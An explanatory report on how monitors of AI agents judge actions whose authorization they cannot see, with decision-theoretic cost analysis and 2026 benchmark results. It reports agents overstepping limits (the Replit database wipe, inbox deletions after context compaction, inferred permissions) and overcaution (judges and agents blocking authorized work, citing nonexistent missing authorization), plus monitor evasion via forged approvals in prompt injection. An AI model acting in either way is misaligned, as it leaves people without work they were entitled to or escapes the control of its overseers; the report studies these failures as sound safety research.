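# Monitoring AI agents when permission for an action is hidden from the monitor

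## What makes an action authorized, and why can a monitor fail to see it?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, sending messages or making payments. Organizations often pair agents with a monitor, a system that examines an agent's actions, before or after they run, and can allow an action, block it, ask a person or raise an alert. Some monitors are short lists of fixed rules, and others are AI models that read much of what the agent does. All of them have trouble judging an action that is acceptable with permission but a serious breach without it when they cannot see whether permission was given.

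Suppose an agent in a company's finance department sends two identical emails with the payroll file attached to an outside accounting firm. The finance director approved one of them last week, but nobody approved the other. The approved email is routine work, while the unapproved one leaks the salary and bank details of everyone at the company. A monitor that sees only the emails has to treat them alike. If it stops both, it stops an authorized action, which is a false block. If it lets both through, it allows an unauthorized action, which is a miss. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on how people approve agents' actions, describes this general difficulty, in which the information a reviewer needs to judge an action may lie outside the action.

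### Access is not authorization

The principal is the person or organization on whose behalf the agent acts, in this case the company. Authorization is permission from someone entitled to give it, for a particular action, object, purpose and period. A grant is one act of authorization, or the record of that act, and its scope is the actions, objects, purposes and periods it covers. Delegation is the passing of authority from a principal to an agent, or from one agent to another. Much of this vocabulary is older than computers. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of these terms on American agency law, in which an agent acts on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

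Access is what the computer systems let the agent do, authorized or not. The payroll agent needs a mailbox and the right to read the payroll folder to send the approved email, and the same access lets it send the unapproved one. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) also distinguish authorization from authentication, which establishes who is making a request. An agent can prove its identity and hold a valid credential but still lack the authority for a particular request. Zhang and colleagues deliberately built the gap between access and authorization into their test environment, where agents can delete the files in their workspace but that ability does not give them permission to do so.

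This gap has already led to data loss. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* describe a software project on the coding platform Replit in July 2025. The user had repeatedly told the agent that the code was frozen, but on the ninth day it ran a destructive change against the live database and wiped the records of about 1,200 executives and as many companies. The user later restored the records. The freeze existed only in the user's instructions, and the agent's credentials still gave it access to the production system.

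A case involving a human employee closely resembles the payroll example. In November 2013 the British supermarket chain Morrisons asked Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor with a grudge against the company, to send the payroll data of its entire workforce to its external auditors. According to the press summary of the UK Supreme Court's *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc (Appellant) v Various Claimants (Respondents)* (2020), Skelton did so, kept a personal copy, and put the data on a public file-sharing site early the next year. The court held that Morrisons was not liable for the disclosure, because it had authorized Skelton only to send the data to the auditors, and the fact that his job gave him the opportunity to publish it was not enough. A monitor that checked only whether Skelton was allowed to handle the payroll data would have found that he was.

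An action can be unauthorized even if its result is harmless. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete. The agent deletes a handful on its own, and they turn out to be promotions. The user has lost nothing of value, but this is still overreach, because the agent exceeded its permission while trying to help.

### What authorization turns on

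Whether an action is authorized depends first on who gave permission and whether that person had the authority to give it. If company policy reserves a decision for the finance director, a payroll clerk's approval doesn't authorize it, even though it may look just like the director's. Surapani and colleagues point out that the person using an agent may ask for something that the organization running the agent prohibits. The action is then unauthorized even though the monitor can see a clear instruction.

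Whether an action is authorized also depends on what the grant covers. In the UT Austin slides, an approval covers one exact effect and never a goal. If someone approves publishing a set of grades and a score then changes, the approval no longer applies. By that standard, the director's approval of the March payroll file does not cover April's. Many workplaces are looser. A director who tells the agent to send the accountants whatever they need for the audit has given a broad grant, and probably meant to.

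Whether an action is authorized can depend on its purpose alone. The accounting firm may be entitled to the file for the audit but not for a sales pitch about pensions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, describes a failure in which permission for one purpose silently broadens to cover another. Agents that start afresh with every task avoid this problem only because their permissions reset.

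Permissions also end. The director may have approved the email on Monday and withdrawn the approval on Wednesday. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested what agents do when an approval's owner revokes it after the agent has seen it. When nothing signaled the change, all five models mostly went ahead, even when they could have discovered the revocation with their tools. Software often makes permissions hard to withdraw. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems for agents and found only six that clearly let users change or revoke a permission after giving it.

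The last fact is who owns the thing the agent acts on. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the reviewer inside the company's coding agent, describes a user who said "cancel my job." The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job could have belonged to someone else, in which case the user's permission would not have covered deleting it.

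### Recorded elsewhere, unrecorded or undecided

Suppose the monitor looks for the finance director's approval of the payroll email and finds none. The email may be a leak, but there are also three innocent explanations, and each needs a different remedy.

The director may have recorded approval of the email in the company's ticketing system, which the monitor does not read. The remedy is to connect the monitor to that system or to attach the approval to the request in a form the monitor can verify.

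Or the director may have given permission by phone. The permission is real, but no system has a record of it, so connecting more systems to the monitor won't help. Somebody has to ask the director. The company can also require written approval for payroll data from now on, but that won't create a record of permissions people have already given out loud.

Sometimes nobody has decided whether an action is allowed. Suppose the accounting firm wants the file sent straight to a subcontractor it hired yesterday, and no one at the company has considered whether payroll data may go there. A better monitor would not help, because someone entitled to make the decision still has to make it. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), such cases will keep arising however careful people are, because new sub-goals emerge while an agent works and users cannot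 specify every permission before a task begins. The agent's maker cannot settle these questions for everyone either. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines. The rule is too strict for a traveler who wants a specialist booking service to have them, and too loose for one who wants them never to leave the computer.

If a monitor treats an undecided question as an unrecorded grant, it ends up guessing what the director would have said. It can also mistake a grant in the ticketing system for an undecided question and needlessly ask the director something they have already answered.

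### Why the monitor lacks the record

A monitor often can't see that an action is authorized because of how organizations arrange their software. Surapani and colleagues observe that the model choosing an action, the user who asked for the work, the program holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be separate. Each has only part of the information about whether the action is authorized. Approvals tend to be kept somewhere else, such as in a ticket, a contract or a chat thread, and a spoken approval leaves no text.

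In other cases the monitor has the record, but it is too vague to use. "Handle my travel," an example in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), sets no spending limit and leaves open whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket or who may see the traveler's identity documents. Some products fill such gaps by inferring permission. Michael and Roesner set Anthropic's Claude chatbot to require approval before it used a tool, but it created an email draft without asking them. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. The same inference would be more serious if applied to the payroll file than to an email draft.

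Permissions also drop out of an agent's working memory. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on long jobs the software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, a step known as compaction. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, reported that an agent running on the open-source system OpenClaw had deleted Yue's inbox (Fortune, 2026). In an explanation reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Yue said the agent had been told to suggest deletions and "don't action until I tell you to," but compaction had lost that instruction.

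Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, based an experiment on that incident. They gave an agent the same kind of inbox task with the same condition, let the software summarize the conversation, and then prompted the agent to continue without authorizing any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the summary. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the condition. Repeating the condition right after the summary reduced the number to 13, so the omission accounted for most of the violations but not all. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports a larger difference for an agent that had to wait for approval before rolling back a software release. The violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the agent's constraints and 87% when it left them out.

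These experiments use tasks built to expose the problem. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) instead studied 44 real coding sessions and extracted 269 constraints that users had set. The summaries kept 81% of them, far more than the 17% that Wang and colleagues found on average for constraints they had inserted into long conversations. The real sessions are probably the better guide to everyday use. But their summaries dropped 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone, compared with 6.2% of the requirements about what to build. A monitor that relies on the summary therefore sees most of the task but misses many of its limits, so the agent appears to have broader permission than the user gave it.

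Finally, designers sometimes deliberately withhold the record from the monitor to guard against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content that an agent reads to make it serve someone other than its principal. An attacker could send the payroll agent an invoice that falsely states that the finance director has approved the transfer of the payroll file. If the monitor reads whatever the agent reads, it sees the forged approval too, perhaps along with the agent's own confident argument for sending the file. Anthropic's reviewer therefore sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's prose or the results that its tools return. As a result, it also can't see a genuine approval that reached the agent by email. Researchers in AI control, who study how to use AI models safely even if the models are working against the people in charge of them, have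 the same reason to distrust an agent's account of its own permissions.

### The reference monitor

Classical computer security has a standard design for a monitor that must check who may do what, called the reference monitor. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presented it as the central idea of an expert panel advising the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer when any of them might be hostile. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a stored list of what that program's user may do. The list can be a grid, with a row for each user or program and a column for each file or device. A cell might contain "read" or "write," or be empty.

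Anderson required that the mechanism be tamperproof, that no program be able to bypass it, and that it be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. The Honeywell operating system GCOS III failed on size alone, with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

An outside authority decided what was permitted and filled in the grid beforehand, so the reference monitor never had to work that out. The grid might allow the payroll agent to read the payroll folder and send email, in which case both emails pass. A finer grid could include the recipient, the purpose and an expiry date, but somebody would have to write those entries. *Agenra* (2026), a modern reference monitor for AI agents, also depends on rules supplied from outside and cannot enforce a requirement they omit. The application installs the rules for the user's task, the monitor checks each of the agent's calls before the call runs,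 and the agent cannot change the rules or issue approvals.

With AI agents, permission usually comes in ordinary language. Six of the 21 systems in Michael and Roesner's survey have users write their permissions that way, and another five have an AI model predict the permissions from context. Someone or something then has to turn sentences into entries in the grid. If a language model does this when the agent acts, two of Anderson's requirements are hard to meet. Nobody can test such a model completely, and an attacker who can add text to its input may be able to change its decision without touching its code.

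*Kairos* (2026) combines a stored policy with a judge, which the paper calls an oracle, for actions the policy doesn't cover. The monitor blocks actions the policy forbids, allows those it permits, and refers the rest to the judge. But the policy doesn't show why an action isn't covered. The director's approval may be recorded in the ticketing system, known only to the director, or never given, and the judge still has to decide whether to allow the email.

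## How many mistakes does the missing information force?

Suppose the payroll agent sends the accounting firm 100 identical emails, and the finance director authorized 90 of them. A monitor that can't tell which emails were authorized makes 90 false blocks if it blocks them all and 10 misses if it allows them all. All numbers in the payroll example, here and below, are illustrative.

The monitor could also block at random. Tossing a coin for each email gives about 45 false blocks and 5 misses, and whatever the probability of blocking, each miss avoided adds nine false blocks on average. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), a study of systems that watch computers for break-ins, uses random detectors as a minimum standard that any detector worth installing has to beat. A detector that flags half of all events at random catches half the intrusions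 but also flags half the innocent activity.

A more capable model that sees the same information about the emails does no better, because although it may work out that nine in ten are authorized, it can't tell which ones. Helman and Liepins (1993) proved a general version of this in *Statistical foundations of audit trail analysis for the detection of computer misuse*. They treated legitimate use and misuse as two random processes that generate records, and showed that the accuracy of any detector is limited by how much the processes differ in those records. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about AI agents in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, where a safe agent and a leaky one produce the same observation.

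Real authorized and unauthorized emails are seldom identical. One may be sent at three in the morning, or to an address with a letter changed, and a stronger model will detect more of these signs. Helman and Liepins note that practical detectors can fall far short of the theoretical limit, so better models can still improve detection. But the limit itself changes only if the monitor is given information that differs between authorized and unauthorized emails.

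### Allow, block or ask

The monitor has to weigh each error by the harm it causes, because leaking everyone's bank details is far worse than delaying an email. If it only counted errors, it would allow everything, since that makes 10 errors and blocking everything makes 90.

Let p be the probability that the action is unauthorized, and e the probability that a person who is asked wrongly approves an unauthorized action. Let M be the loss from a miss, B the loss from a false block, and A the loss from asking, which is mostly the person's time. Allowing the action does harm only if it is unauthorized, so the expected loss is pM. Blocking it does harm only if it is authorized, so the expected loss is (1 − p)B. Asking always incurs A, plus M if the action is unauthorized and the person approves it. The expected loss is therefore A + peM, assuming the person always answers and never refuses an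 authorized action. The monitor should choose the option with the lowest expected loss.

In the payroll example, p is 0.1. If we measure losses in units of one false block, B is 1, and we can set M to 20 and A to 0.5 for illustration. The expected loss is then 2 for allowing and 0.9 for blocking. Asking has the lowest expected loss, 0.5, if the person never errs.

Setting the formulas equal shows where the best choice changes. If the person asked never errs, allowing has the lowest expected loss when p is below 2.5%, asking when p is between 2.5% and 50%, and blocking when p is above 50%. If there is nobody to ask, the monitor should switch from allowing to blocking at p = B/(M + B), or about 4.8%.

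*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes the same rule in LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut did nothing if the probability was below one threshold, filled in the appointment without asking if it was above a second, and asked the user if it was between the two.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies similar reasoning to robots that take instructions in ordinary language, and counts an instruction as unsafe if the person giving it isn't entitled to do so. It assigns a penalty of 20 to carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 to refusing a clear one, and 1 to asking about a clear one. Asking about an unsafe instruction has a penalty of 2, because a person who insists may still lead the robot to carry it out. If every instruction is either clear or unsafe, the robot should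 act only when the probability that the instruction is clear exceeds 18/19, refuse when it is below 2/5, and ask in between. In tests on written instructions, the system carried out none of the 142 unsafe ones.

People also approve things without reading them. Paid testers approved a dangerous command at a rate of 0.864 in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). With that value of e, asking in the payroll example has an expected loss of about 2.2, the highest of the three choices. At p = 0.1, asking beats blocking only if the person wrongly approves fewer than one in five unauthorized emails. Once e passes about 0.475, asking doesn't have the lowest expected loss at any value of p.

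A finance director who gets one question a month about payroll data would probably do better than the testers. But e depends on how often the monitor sends questions. The testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, so a monitor that sends questions about everything makes each question less useful.

The director may also be on vacation and not answer. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026), a paper about agents that act on what they hear, such as a voice on television saying "order more milk," accounts for questions that don't settle whether an action is permitted. If the payroll email stays blocked when a question goes unanswered, asking does worse than blocking once about 44% of questions go unanswered, even if the person asked never makes a mistake.

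### What a piece of evidence is worth

Instead of asking the director, the monitor could look for a record of the approval. When it finds evidence, it can use Bayes' rule to update p, based on how often that evidence accompanies authorized actions and how often it accompanies unauthorized ones.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 payroll emails are unauthorized, and a vague request, such as "sort out whatever the accountants need," accompanies 80% of the authorized emails and 40% of the unauthorized ones. The request then accompanies 7,200 authorized emails and 400 unauthorized ones, so finding it lowers p from 10% to 5.3%. Now suppose a signed grant naming the file and the recipient accompanies 80% of the authorized emails but only 0.1% of the unauthorized ones. The grant then accompanies 7,200 authorized emails and one unauthorized email, so finding it lowers p to about 0.014%. If the monitor looks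 for the grant and finds none, the email is one of the remaining 1,800 authorized and 999 unauthorized emails, and p rises to about 36%.

| What the monitor finds | p | Allow | Block | Ask (e = 0) | Ask (e = 0.864) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the email | 10% | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 2.23 |
| A vague request | 5.3% | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| A signed grant | 0.014% | 0.003 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
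| No signed grant after looking | 36% | 7.14 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 6.67 |

*Expected cost per email, with the same illustrative costs as before.*

The vague request roughly halves p, but with these losses it doesn't change what the monitor should do, so it doesn't help the monitor. Asking still has the lowest expected loss when the person asked is reliable, and blocking still does when that person is careless.

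The signed grant changes the decision because the monitor can allow the emails that carry one and ask about or block the others. The average cost per email falls from 0.5 to about 0.14 if the person it asks is reliable, and from 0.9 to about 0.18 if that person is careless and approves almost anything. The company should pay at most the amount saved for signed grants, which is about 0.36 per email with the reliable person and 0.72, twice as much, with the careless one.

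The vague request and the signed grant appear equally often in authorized cases. The grant is more useful because it hardly ever accompanies an unauthorized email. If forgers could attach a convincing grant to 40% of the unauthorized emails, the grant would be no more useful than the vague request.

A missing grant is stronger evidence that an email is unauthorized when the company keeps thorough records. If the director approves most emails by phone, so that only 10% of authorized emails carry a signed grant, a missing grant raises p only from 10% to 11%. A monitor that blocked every email without a grant would then stop 8,100 of the 9,000 authorized ones.

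A genuine signature also doesn't show that the grant covers this email. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* uses the fact that the probability of several conditions all holding can't exceed the probability of the least likely one. Suppose the monitor is certain that the signature is genuine but only 90% sure that the grant covers April's file as well as March's. Then p is at least 10%, and the monitor is no better off than before it found the grant.

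### Why most blocks can be wrong

In a real company, far fewer than one payroll email in ten is probably unauthorized. When unauthorized actions are rare, even an accurate monitor can block more authorized actions than unauthorized ones. Axelsson illustrates this problem, known as the base-rate fallacy, with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

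Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At that rate, catching only 70% of intrusions lowers the share of real alarms only to about 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms are real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concludes that the limiting factor is the system's ability to avoid false alarms.

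The same calculation applies to a monitor of AI agents. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are unauthorized, and the monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of authorized actions and misses 17% of unauthorized ones, the rates Anthropic measured for the reviewer in its coding agent. The monitor would block about 40 authorized actions and about 8 unauthorized ones, so only about one block in six would be correct. If 1,000 of the 10,000 actions were unauthorized, as in the payroll example, 96% of its blocks would be correct.

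Tests of monitors therefore overstate how often alarms are correct if they contain a much larger share of bad cases than real use does. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested failure detectors on a collection of agent runs, 87% of which had failed, and almost every alarm was correct. At a 10% false-alarm rate, one of the detectors caught 63% of the failures. If only 5% of runs failed, a quarter of its alarms would be correct, and at a 1% failure rate, 6% would be.

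A stricter setting catches more unauthorized actions but can add many more false blocks. The first stage of Anthropic's reviewer, which errs toward blocking, had a false-block rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%. On the 10,000 actions above, using that stage alone would catch about one more unauthorized action and add about 810 false blocks. That is worthwhile only if a miss is nearly 800 times as harmful as a false block.

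Blocking can still be the right decision when most blocks are wrong. In this example, an action the monitor flags has about a 17% chance of being unauthorized, and blocking is cheaper than allowing once that chance exceeds 4.8%. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) calculates when it pays to follow a detector. For one detector, with a missed intrusion costing 500 times as much as a false alarm, it finds that an administrator should ignore every alarm if fewer than about 7 in 100 million attempts to use the system are intrusions, and treat every attempt as an intrusion if more than about 7 in 1,000 are. With the illustrative payroll costs and Anthropic's error rates, the monitor's verdict is worth following when between roughly 0.024% and 23% of actions are unauthorized.

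The larger danger is that the people who handle false alarms may stop trusting the monitor. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but cites studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These studies suggest that most operators will have lost all faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. In the earlier formula, many false alarms raise e.

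*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. Waiting makes sense against an intruder who keeps setting off alarms, but it does little to stop a payroll file from leaving the company in a single email.

### When the costs or the base rate are unknown

A rough estimate of how harmful each mistake is can sometimes be enough. At p = 0.1, blocking does less harm on average than allowing whenever a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false block. A company that is sure a payroll leak is that bad can choose blocking over allowing without deciding whether M is 20 or 200. The exact value of M matters more when the choice is between blocking and asking someone who makes mistakes.

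Ulvila and Gaffney suggest basing the cost estimates on an organization's own experience. A false alarm takes up staff time and slows the system for its users, while a missed intrusion leads to damage and repairs. They think industry surveys can suggest a range but can't replace this analysis. Derner treats the costs as a statement of the operator's preferences, not as an estimate. Horvitz also let users set LookOut's two thresholds directly, which amounts to choosing the costs without writing them down.

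Telling an AI monitor the penalties for errors and letting it decide may not be enough. Derner cites earlier experiments in which stating the penalties barely changed language models' willingness to abstain, or moved it in the right direction but not nearly enough.

An unknown base rate is a bigger problem, because it can reverse the decision. If 10% of payroll emails are unauthorized, a missing signed grant raises p to 36%, and the monitor should ask. If 0.1% are unauthorized, the same missing grant raises p to about 0.5%, and the monitor should let the email through. The company can't tell from the monitor's log which case it is in, because unauthorized actions that the monitor allowed look like any other allowed action, and a blocked action may have been authorized. The rate can also jump when an attacker starts sending the agent forged invoices.

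Researchers also have difficulty finding a realistic base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI monitors can predict from an agent's early steps that it will later act unethically. It used a base rate of 8%, roughly the share of chatbot requests that are malicious, as the closest available stand-in. At that rate, a monitor that correctly classifies 90% of both bad and good cases would still be wrong in 56% of its alarms. No model in the main comparison caught at least three quarters of the bad cases while keeping at least 70% of its alarms correct.

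The rule can also fail when the monitor's estimate of p is wrong. In pattern recognition, Chow's rule sets the confidence below which a classifier should decline to decide. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. Derner ran into a related problem when estimating probabilities by asking a model the same question ten times and counting the answers. The ten answers were often unanimous, so the count did little to distinguish easy cases from doubtful ones. For two of the six model configurations, a system that relied on this vote alone never carried out a clear instruction. Combining the vote with graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk fixed this.

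Some rules don't use the estimates. In *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), an agent may not take an outside action if its authorization is unknown, but it may still ask for permission. For the 100 payroll emails, the agent would ask the director 100 questions, 90 of them about emails the director had already authorized. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* instead recommends setting a detector's threshold by the number of alerts that staff can handle, but this does not establish how many unauthorized actions fall below the threshold.

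## Which way do AI judges err when authorization decides the case?

The calculations above took a monitor's error rates as given. When the monitor is an AI model judging the evidence, those rates depend on how the model weighs permission against the action's appearance. In 2026, several teams tested AI judges on cases where the correct verdict depends on authorization. Some found judges that stop a large share of authorized work, and others found judges that let most unauthorized actions through.

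### Authorized work that looks dangerous

*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) contains 106 scenarios, each of which stops just before a workplace agent does something with real consequences, such as wiring a payment. The judge reads the user's request, the proposed action and the available evidence, which may include policies, signatures and audit records. It then allows the action or holds it, and asking a person counts as holding. The right answer is to allow the action in 56 scenarios and to hold it in 50. Serdar and Mertayak tested 30 model conditions, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. They gave every scenario to each condition five times and took the majority answer.

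The judges wrongly held authorized work in 471 of 1,677 cases, or 28.1%. They wrongly allowed unsafe work in 15 of 1,500, or 1.0%.

Many of the scenarios come from public incidents, including the Replit deletion described earlier. Twenty-four recreate a harmful incident, so the right answer is to hold, and the judges were correct 98.5% of the time. Another 13 are mirrors, which look like an incident but reverse the evidence, so the agent should proceed. The judges were correct on these 63.8% of the time.

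One pair of scenarios draws on Robodebt, an Australian scheme that claimed welfare debts by averaging people's annual income. In the first, an agent is about to send 12,400 people debt notices based on that method. The evidence includes a legal review that found the method unlawful and an approval memo that is three years old. The AI judges held the notices in all 30 conditions. In the mirror scenario, the agent is about to send one notice for an overpayment of 2,840 Australian dollars. Signed records confirm that the law allows the notice, the case meets the legal test and due process was followed. The judges allowed the notice in only six of the 30 conditions. In another mirror scenario, the fairness checks for a credit-limit increase were complete and signed, but the judges did not allow the increase in any condition.

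The two debt scenarios differ in scale as well as permission, and one notice can do far less harm than 12,400. That should have made the mirror easier to allow, so its low score is more striking. But it also makes the pair a less clean comparison than two identical payroll emails.

### How well the result holds up

The benchmark's owners set the labels. Three human raters then labeled the scenarios independently, and their majority matched the owners' labels on 93 of 106 (87.7%). Fleiss's kappa was 0.69, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Scoring against the raters' majority labels instead raises false blocks to 41.1% and lowers misses to 0.36%.

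Those two figures are consistent only if the raters would have allowed the action in all 13 disputed scenarios, where the owners wanted it held. So the raters found the judges even more overcautious than the owners did. Relabeling also shrinks the accuracy gap between incidents and mirrors from 34.6 points to about 4, because the judges now count as wrong on roughly a third of the incidents, while their accuracy on the mirrors doesn't change. The relabeled results still support the claim that judges are too strict, but not the claim that resemblance to a famous incident misleads them.

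A judge that held everything would score 47.2%, and one that allowed everything would score 52.8%. All 30 conditions beat both. The weakest, GPT-5.4 nano with reasoning off, scored 58.5% and held 80% of the authorized work.

The 28.1% is a poor guide to how often judges block authorized work in everyday use. Going by their titles, about two dozen of the 56 proceed scenarios recreate past refusals by AI products, such as a chatbot declining to translate an academic text. Choosing cases that AI has already got wrong pushes the rate up. Serdar and Mertayak also did not match the two groups of scenarios for difficulty. In 17 scenarios, their software had attached a warning flag based on keyword matches, in one case to the word "score" in a signed audit reference. Without those 17, false blocks fall to 19.4% and misses are 1.25%, which is still a large imbalance.

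The judge's instructions may matter more than any of this. The judge was to ask a person only when an action was "materially risky," with external, sensitive and costly actions listed as examples. The instructions did not explain that valid authorization can settle the risk. A debt notice is external even when it is authorized, so a judge that held one may have been following its instructions. Serdar and Mertayak also had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro label the scenarios as annotators, without seeing the answers. The three models' majority matched the owners' labels on 97.2% of scenarios. As judges, the same models scored between 79% and 87%, so they often failed to give answers they could evidently work out.

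### Changing the look and the permission separately

Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, built 1,000 families of four tasks that share the same tools and workflow. In each family, one task is plainly harmless, one is plainly harmful, one sounds alarming but is authorized, and one sounds routine but leads to a forbidden action. The models are the agents doing the work rather than separate judges, so a failure can also come from incompetence.

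GPT-5.5 avoided the forbidden action in 99.5% of the routine-sounding tasks, but completed only 28.7% of the alarming ones it was authorized to do. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 99.9% and 40.4%. In 16 of the 17 configurations tested, the most common failure within a task family was to get only the authorized task wrong. Lack of ability explains little of this, since the open model Qwen3.8-27B completed 37.1% of the alarming authorized tasks, while an "uncensored" version of it completed 90.2%. The uncensored version avoided only 66.4% of the forbidden actions, compared with 97.4% for the original. The same caution that leads these models to avoid forbidden actions also seems to keep them from completing authorized ones.

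The high scores on forbidden tasks should be discounted somewhat. Every family started from a request to do harm, such as fraud or harassment, and half concern cybercrime. Models get a lot of training against such things. An unapproved email to the company's own accountants, by contrast, is wrong only because nobody allowed it. *DelegationBench* (2026) studies how agents behave in such cases, where an action is benign and possible but may not be permitted.

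*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the payroll example. It contains 135 pairs of requests to an agent at an invented consulting firm. Both versions in a pair have the same request, document and file, and differ only in one fact about permission. In some pairs, that fact is whether the software has verified the author of a memo that asks for a file. In others, it is whether the user's session has the right to do what the request asks.

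When the software hid these facts, ten models carried out both requests in 55% of the pairs and neither in 34%. Siu and colleagues then labeled each document with its author and gave the models a list of what the session was allowed to do. The share of unauthorized requests that the models carried out fell from 60% to 14.5%, but they still failed 37% of the authorized ones, compared with 39% before. Some of these failures occurred because the test stopped after five turns. In an audit of 500 failures on authorized requests, 22% were refusals in which the model said the material was sensitive, with explanations such as "this is HR data." In another 12%, the model said authorization was missing, though the software had never reported that. An agent like this might refuse to send a payroll file because of what it contains, even if the finance director had approved sending it.

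### Verdicts that don't move

A study of a different kind of judge, *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026), may help explain why evidence of permission has so little effect. The researchers had 13 AI judges sort users' requests into safe and unsafe, then changed the definition of safety. One new definition counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted every mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a question about where to find help. On 779 requests in four languages, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, when they should have changed more than 15%. They were about as accurate with no definition as with the standard one.

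The judges could follow the new definitions reasonably well. When Alloula and colleagues kept the content of the definitions but called the categories 1 and 2, with no mention of safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. The judges could also use new facts, since an explanation of recent slang improved their verdicts on requests that used it. But they tended not to apply a rule that contradicted their training about what is dangerous.

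The judges were rigid in both directions. When the second definition called for stricter verdicts, they did not become strict enough. If judges treat permission the same way, they will stop an alarming action that someone has authorized and allow a harmless-looking one that nobody has. This is an extrapolation, because these judges rated the content of requests and had no grants to read. A grant combines a fact, such as the director's approval of this email, with a rule about what is now acceptable. Judges might take in the fact more easily than the rule.

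### Tests that find the opposite error

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested the reviewer in Anthropic's Claude Code on maintenance jobs such as clearing out old files. They made the user's aim clear but deliberately left the limits vague. The reviewer let through 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions it examined, compared with the 17% Anthropic had measured in real use. It also blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones.

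Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same jobs on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. The products' permission reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions and blocked between 10% and 37% of authorized ones. They were not statistically more likely to block out-of-scope actions than authorized ones.

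These judges were missing information about what the agent was allowed to do. In one job, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files belonging to a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the user doesn't mention that in the request. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke limits of this kind, which appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. When the researchers resubmitted the same actions with a sentence stating the limits, both kinds of error fell sharply.

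| Test | What the model is told about permission | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serdar and Mertayak | The evidence that settles the case | 1.0% | 28.1% |
| Siu and colleagues | Nothing | 59.9% | 39.1% |
| Siu and colleagues | The document's author and the session's rights | 14.5% | 37.1% |
| Yang, Zhou and colleagues | A request that omits the limits | 67–92% | 10–42% |
| Yang, Zhou and colleagues | The same request with the limits stated | 8–26% | 2–3% |

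*For Siu and colleagues, a false block is any authorized request that the model failed to complete.*

If one payroll email in ten is unauthorized, the overcautious judges in the first row would incur an average penalty of about 0.27 per email under the illustrative penalties used earlier. Claude Code's reviewer would average about 1.72 when requests omit the limits, almost twice the penalty for blocking every email, and about 0.18 when the limits are stated.

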